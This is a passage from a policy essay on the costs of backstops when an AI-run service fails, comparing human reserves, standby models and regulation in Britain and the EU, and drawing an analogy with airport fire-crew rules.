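The full test would leave 570,000 customers waiting, so the invented service could not reasonably run it. It could run a smaller test in which the AI kept handling 95% of cases and the reserve handled the other 10,000 a day with every AI tool switched off. Starting on a Friday evening would include nights and a weekend. The smaller test would take about 924 shifts, nearly two for each of the 495 people in a full-time reserve. One test could include at most 37% of a 2,475-person rotation, so the operator would need at least three tests to reach everyone.

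The smaller test would not show whether the reserve could work while everyone else's cases piled up. The operator could test that separately by switching the AI off completely for 15 minutes at an average time of day, which would delay about 2,100 cases. Fifteen minutes is long enough to check whether the alarm sounds, urgent cases reach the right queue and the telephone system keeps working.

Staff should not know the date of either test, or they may spend the week before it revising. The operator should also record each day's results separately. If the reserve cleared 7,000 cases on the first day and 10,000 on the third, its members would have been relearning the job during the test. The operator should base its guaranteed minimum on 7,000, because most outages end before the third day.

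## What does each backstop cost, and who is obliged to provide one?

A full-time human reserve would cost the invented service several times as much as its AI. If each post costs the operator $70,000 a year, including pay, taxes, office space and management, the 495 posts needed to guarantee 5% of normal volume would cost about $35 million a year, or 47 cents for each of the service's 73 million annual cases. If the AI costs 10 cents a case, it costs $7.3 million a year, about a fifth as much as the reserve. Enough staff to do all the work by hand, about 9,900 posts, would cost about $690 million a year.

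The 10 cents per case is also an assumption. At 5,000 tokens a case, it equals $20 per million tokens, which allows for the software and monitoring around the model. A price of 5 or 20 cents would barely change the comparison, because a person's work on one case costs about $9.50. The time per case matters much more. If cases took 24 minutes by hand instead of 12, the 5% minimum would need 991 posts and cost $69 million.

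### The price of a standby model

Suppose a smaller model from another provider costs $1 per million tokens it reads and $5 per million it writes. If it reads 4,500 tokens and writes 500 for each case, a case costs 0.7 cents and a day's cases cost $1,400. Sending it 1% of real cases all year, to reveal faults early, would cost about $5,000.

Most of the expense is in making sure the backup model is available and works. Reserving enough capacity for twice the average load would cost about $1 million a year if the provider charged the same rate for reserved capacity as for capacity in use. Two engineers to maintain the instructions and the failover software might cost $300,000. For a yearly test, staff would also have to work out the right answers to 10,000 past cases, which would take 2,000 hours and cost about $95,000. The total is about $1.4 million a year.

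An open-weight model on rented servers costs more. At an assumed $25 an hour, each server would cost $219,000 a year. If each handles 2,500 tokens a second, the operator would need ten servers for twice the average load and one spare, which would cost $2.4 million a year in total. Five engineers to look after them at all hours would add $750,000. The rent could range from $0.9 million to $5.5 million, depending on the speed of each server. All these prices are assumptions, and an operator should replace them with current quotations.

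| Backstop | Share of normal volume | Cost a year | Cost per ordinary case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second provider's small model, with reserved capacity | Up to 100% | $1.4 million | 2 cents |
| Open-weight model on rented servers | Up to 100% | $3.3 million | 4.5 cents |
| The same, for urgent cases only | 5% | $1.3 million | 2 cents |
| Full-time human reserve | 5% | $35 million | 47 cents |
| Staff for every case | 100% | $690 million | $9.50 |

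Restricting the open-weight model to urgent cases reduces its volume to a twentieth but cuts the cost by less than two-thirds, because the operator still needs the engineers and the tests.

The table leaves out the cost of the backup's mistakes. The weak backup in the earlier example made 10,000 more wrong decisions a day than the main model. If each cost $20 to correct, the extra mistakes would cost $200,000 a day, more than 100 times the price of the backup's tokens. An operator should therefore be willing to pay much more for a backup that makes fewer mistakes. But if the main system were down for 88 hours a year, the extra mistakes would add only about $730,000 to the yearly cost of the weak backup.

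### What if the reserve has other work?

Having the full-time reserve handle live cases offsets almost none of its wages. Its 495 members would do 10,000 cases a day that the AI would have done for $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The work is still valuable for other reasons, such as keeping skills fresh and producing unaided answers for tests.

Costs change much more if the members have other useful jobs, because the operator then pays only for the days they spend on unaided cases, at about $308 a day. The table uses an assumed time of 15 minutes per case for people who do this work one day a week or less.

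| Arrangement | People | Staff time, less the AI work saved | Share of volume in a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full time, standing by | 495 | $34.7 million | 5% |
| Full time, on live cases | 495 | $34.3 million | 5% |
| Live cases one day a week | 2,475 | $34.4 million | 20% |
| Live cases one day a month | 620 | $2.3 million | 5% |

The monthly arrangement has further costs. If 15% of its members left each year, 93 newcomers would each first need three months of unaided work, at a total cost of $1.6 million. Separate logins, phones and computers might cost $2,000 a person, or $1.2 million in total. These additions bring the arrangement's cost to about $5.2 million a year, which is less than a sixth of the cost of a full-time team and not much more than the cost of an open-weight model.

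A reserve drawn from existing employees is a bargain only if monthly practice is enough, which nobody seems to have tested for this kind of work. The operator must also already employ 620 people whose usual work can wait. Calling them all in would interrupt work worth about $120,000 a day, which is small compared with the other costs. A company that has replaced nearly all its staff with AI would have too few people to call in, so it would have to pay for a full-time reserve.

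### When is a reserve worth its cost?

A human reserve pays for itself when

C < pL

where C is its yearly cost, p is the chance in any year of a failure that only the reserve can cover, and L is the loss it averts in that failure. Events that the second model can handle don't count towards p. If the main AI has a 10% chance each year of a ten-day failure, and the second model fails in half of those events, p is 5%. It would be a little lower if the same events sometimes stopped the staff from working.

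In ten days, the reserve would decide about 100,000 urgent cases. Suppose first that the service handles a shop's refunds, and that an urgent customer who gets no answer loses an average of $200 in late fees and borrowing. The reserve would prevent $20 million in losses, so at a p of 5% it is worth $1 million a year. Even the monthly reserve costs five times that, so the operator would do better to improve its second model.

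Now suppose the same number of urgent cases are requests for medicine and emergency housing, and each unanswered case does $2,000 of harm. L is then $200 million and the reserve is worth $10 million a year. That justifies the monthly reserve at $5.2 million but not a full-time one at $35 million. The next table shows how much harm each unanswered case must do for either reserve to pay for itself.

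| Chance a year of a ten-day failure that only people can cover | Break-even harm per case, monthly reserve | Break-even harm per case, full-time reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5,200 | $35,000 |
| 5% | $1,040 | $7,000 |
| 10% | $520 | $3,500 |
| 20% | $260 | $1,750 |

A better second model makes the human reserve less valuable. If the second model failed in only a tenth of the main system's ten-day failures, p would fall to 1%, and the reserve for medicine and housing would be worth $2 million a year instead of $10 million. An operator should therefore choose its second model before working out the value of a human reserve.

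The least reliable figure in these calculations is p. Other models kept working during the 19-day suspension of Fable 5, so an operator with a tested backup can learn almost nothing about p from it. The operator can instead calculate how likely a failure must be for a reserve to be worth its cost. For medicine and housing, the monthly reserve pays for itself if both models fail for ten days at least once every 38 years, and the full-time reserve does if this happens at least once every six years or so. People who disagree about the exact risk may still agree on whether it is above or below these thresholds.

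Many failures will also be shorter. A reserve prevents little harm in outages of two days or less, however often they happen, because they are within the limit suggested earlier for urgent cases.

### Why a firm might buy too little

The calculation for medicine and housing included the harm to everyone, but the operator may bear only part of it. If customers get little compensation and can't easily leave, the operator might lose $200 for a case that does $2,000 of harm. The reserve is then worth $1 million a year to the operator, the same as for the shop. A self-interested firm would not buy it, even though customers and the public would gain nearly twice its cost.

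Customers can't easily correct this by choosing a better-prepared firm, because they can't see a reserve until it's needed. A firm that pays for a full-time reserve has to charge more or earn less than a rival without one, though on most days the two offer the same service.

Failures that hit many firms at once weaken the incentive further. A bank whose AI fails alone may lose customers to its competitors, but if the competitors use the same provider, the customers have nowhere better to go. Nor does any single firm have reason to pay for the stability of the whole system. In the 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, the three largest suppliers of access to AI models accounted for 54% of such supply relationships, according to Lewis Silkin. For cloud and computing, the figure was 79%. CNA's *Financial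 services AI dangers highlighted by regulator's review* reported that a review for the FCA by its executive director Sheldon Mills warned of common points of failure across the financial system.

Many firms appear to have prepared little. *AI in UK Financial Services* (National Law Review, 2026), a law firm's account of FCA findings published in October, reports that some had built products around a single model with no workable alternative or exit plan, and that one had to redesign its product when the provider retired the model. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that 24% of respondents in the survey claimed deep knowledge of the AI systems they had bought, compared with 77% for those they had built. For the most important bought systems, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and the contract.

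These figures don't prove that firms spend too little, since a firm whose customers can wait may be right to keep no reserve. They also describe only the firms that answered. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that most of the detailed findings come from 105 full responses. But 40% of respondents call their critical dependence on suppliers a high or severe concern today, and 63% expect it to be one within three years.

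### Could a mandate cost more than it saves?

AI-scaled services differ so much in the harm their failures do that a law making all of them keep a minimum human capacity could cost more than the harm it prevents. In a hypothetical group of 100 services of the same size, ten handle medicine and housing, 90 handle refunds, and each has a 5% chance of a ten-day failure that only people can cover. Making all 100 keep a monthly reserve would cost $520 million a year and avert $190 million of expected harm. Applying the law only to the ten that handle medicine and housing would cost $52 million and avert $100 million.

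A fixed share of volume is also a poor measure of need. If the invented service began answering another 200,000 simple questions a day, such as when a refund will arrive, a 5% rule would double its reserve even though it had no more urgent cases. The operator might decide not to answer those questions. A full-time reserve adds 47 cents to a case that costs 10 cents, so a strict rule could make some services too expensive to offer, and people would go without them every day instead of only during a failure. A better rule would base the minimum reserve on the number of urgent cases.

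Making operators pay for the harm would avoid some of these problems, because each could then choose the cheapest way to prevent it. Mastercard similarly makes banks liable for payments that stand-in processing approves on their behalf. Liability works less well for a rare disaster. An operator with $50 million in assets can't pay for $200 million of harm, so it has little reason to prepare for the other $150 million unless the law also makes it buy insurance.

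### British rules on results and suppliers

Britain's operational resilience rules specify the result that banks, insurers and some other financial firms must achieve. A firm must set an impact tolerance for each important service, map the resources the service depends on, and stay within the tolerance in "severe but plausible" scenarios, as Shelby explains. These duties have applied in full since 2025. No rule sets a number of staff or requires a second AI system, and the FCA does not propose to add rules for AI.

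A bank running a service like the invented one might still need people in order to comply. If its supervisors accepted the loss of one provider as the worst plausible scenario, a tested second model would be enough. If they expected it to plan for a break-in that disabled both models for ten days, it would need something else that could decide urgent cases within two days, such as a human reserve or a rules program. The bank sets its own tolerance, so it could choose a limit longer than two days, although supervisors can challenge that choice.

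The FCA's recent examples of good practice mostly favour a second system. National Law Review reports that the regulator praised one firm for designing its AI service not to depend on a single provider. The FCA also wants firms to keep fallback and exit arrangements in case a model becomes unavailable. Jessica Rusu, its chief data officer, said in October that firms must stress-test their AI systems and plan for failure, according to Legal 500. A staffed manual process could count as a fallback, but the FCA hasn't said how much work such a process should be able to handle.

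Britain also supervises some suppliers directly. Under its critical third parties regime, the Treasury can designate a company whose failure could threaten financial stability. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* announced that the first four designations would take effect on 13 July 2026, for the British or European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November.

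None of the nine mainly develops AI models, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to models through their clouds, but the regulators oversee only the services that are systemic for finance, and the government's announcement didn't list those services. The designation of Google's cloud business therefore doesn't show that regulators supervise its Gemini model.

Parliament's Treasury Committee called on the government to designate major AI and cloud providers before the end of 2026, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. After the July announcement, the committee welcomed the first designations but said the government might need to consider specific AI firms as finance uses more AI, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026). The government expects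 the number of designated providers to stay small.

Designating an AI developer would help customers only indirectly. Designated companies must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026). Regulation Tomorrow's *Government announces first CTP designations* (2026) says the regulators' rules set the outcomes they expect from these companies. Such rules might make an outage at Anthropic rarer or shorter, but they would not have stopped the American government from suspending Fable 5. The Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026) also says that financial firms remain responsible for their own contingency planning.

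Form3, a designated company that processes payments, already runs its backup all the time by using several cloud providers at once. Its chief legal officer said this keeps payments moving when one has trouble, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* (2026). An operator could split its cases between two AI models in the same way. Each model would need enough spare capacity to handle the other's cases, but regular use would reveal faults that might go unnoticed in an idle backup.

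The regulators should soon know more about which firms share suppliers. From 2027, financial firms will have to give them more detailed information about the third parties they rely on, according to Linklaters. The FCA will also apply its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near-misses. Over several years, these reports could support a better estimate of p than any single firm could make.

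### European rules on spare capacity

The European Union comes closer to requiring a second system. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Shelby notes that DORA treats an AI system supporting a financial service like any other information technology. Article 11 requires firms to have continuity plans and test them at least once a year. Article 12 requires all but the smallest firms to keep redundant technology with enough capacity to meet business needs, and their tests must include switching over to it.

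It is less clear that the spare capacity has to include a different AI model. A firm might argue that a second set of servers running the same model is enough. Those servers would protect it from a hardware failure but not from a bad update, the model's withdrawal or a silent failure.

Article 28 of DORA covers longer losses of service. A firm that depends on an outside supplier for a critical function must have an exit strategy, identify alternatives and plan how to move the work to another supplier or bring it in-house. A plan that takes six months to carry out could satisfy this rule for a contract that is ending, but be useless if a government suspended the model overnight. DORA does not require a human reserve, so a firm could bring the work in-house by running an open-weight model itself.

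The EU also supervises critical technology suppliers under DORA. It had designated 19 companies by the time Linklaters wrote about the first British designations.

The EU AI Act applies beyond finance but covers continuity in less detail. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be robust against errors and faults. Redundancy can achieve this and "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a backup is optional. The article regulates the AI system, not the service it supports, so a company could comply by making the system stop safely when something goes wrong, even if its customers then got no answers.

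The Act's main requirement about people, in Article 14, is that they must be able to oversee a high-risk system, override it and stop it. A person can do all this without being able to decide even one case unaided, let alone 10,000 a day.

These duties have not yet started. The EU had planned to apply them from August 2026 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as those that decide who gets public benefits. Shelby described a provisional agreement to postpone this, and the postponement became law on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, also published by the National Law Review. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for these systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The invented service might be only partly covered, because its decisions about benefits would probably count as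 high-risk but its fraud checks on payments probably would not.

| Rule | Who must comply | Does it require people to do the AI's work? | Does it require a second system? | What result does it require? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK operational resilience rules | Banks, insurers and some other financial firms | No | No | Important services stay within their impact tolerances |
| UK critical third parties regime | Nine designated suppliers | No | No | Suppliers manage the risks to their critical services |
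| DORA | Financial firms in the EU | No | Yes, but not clearly a different AI model | Critical functions continue and the firm can change supplier |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, from December 2027 | No | No, a backup is optional | The system withstands errors and faults |

Hospitals and housing agencies, which are outside finance, have even fewer duties under these rules, although some of the people they serve may be the least able to wait.

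### Airport fire crews

Governments sometimes require an operator to pay people to stand by for an event that may never happen. In the United States, Part 139 of the federal aviation regulations requires airports that serve airliners to have fire cover. The amount depends mainly on the length of the aircraft that regularly use the airport. An airport needs one fire vehicle if the longest of these aircraft is under 90 feet, and at least three if it is 200 feet or more.

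The regulations set a time limit instead of a number of firefighters. Within three minutes of an alarm, at least one vehicle must reach the midpoint of the farthest runway that airliners use and begin putting out the fire. The airport must have enough trained people available during all airline operations to drive the vehicles and meet that limit. Each firefighter must take part in a live-fire drill at least once a year.

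If a required fire vehicle breaks down and the airport can't repair or replace it within 48 hours, the airport normally has to limit flights to what the remaining vehicles can protect. A similar rule could require an AI-run service whose reserve failed a test to stop taking on new urgent work until the reserve passed. The operator would then lose money as soon as it let the reserve decline, and could discover the problem before a disaster.

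This requirement is stricter than an impact tolerance because the government sets the limit, rather than the airport. A comparable law for AI-scaled services might require operators to decide every urgent case within two days with all AI switched off. Each operator could then work out how many people it needed, as airports do, and could reduce that number by building simple rules to settle some of the cases.

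The reason for requiring airports to have fire cover applies quite well to AI-run services. Passengers can't judge an airport's fire cover when they book a flight, and they would suffer most if it were missing. The nuclear policy described earlier is less demanding. It requires manual controls that work independently of the digital system, but it doesn't require a plant to hire extra people to do the computer's work.

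The costs are less alike. As an invented example, suppose an airport with 10 million passengers a year employs 60 firefighters at $100,000 each. Fire cover then costs 60 cents a passenger, or 0.3% of a $200 ticket. The invented service's full-time reserve costs 47 cents a case, but that is nearly five times the cost of the AI's work.

Airports can call on neighbouring fire services for help in a large accident, and operators might similarly share a human reserve. If ten services like the invented one shared a team of 495, each would pay $3.5 million a year instead of $35 million. The team would need to know all ten services' rules and have access to their records. Sharing would work if the services failed at different times. If all ten used the same AI provider and lost it together, each would get a tenth of the team, enough to handle 0.5% of its normal volume.
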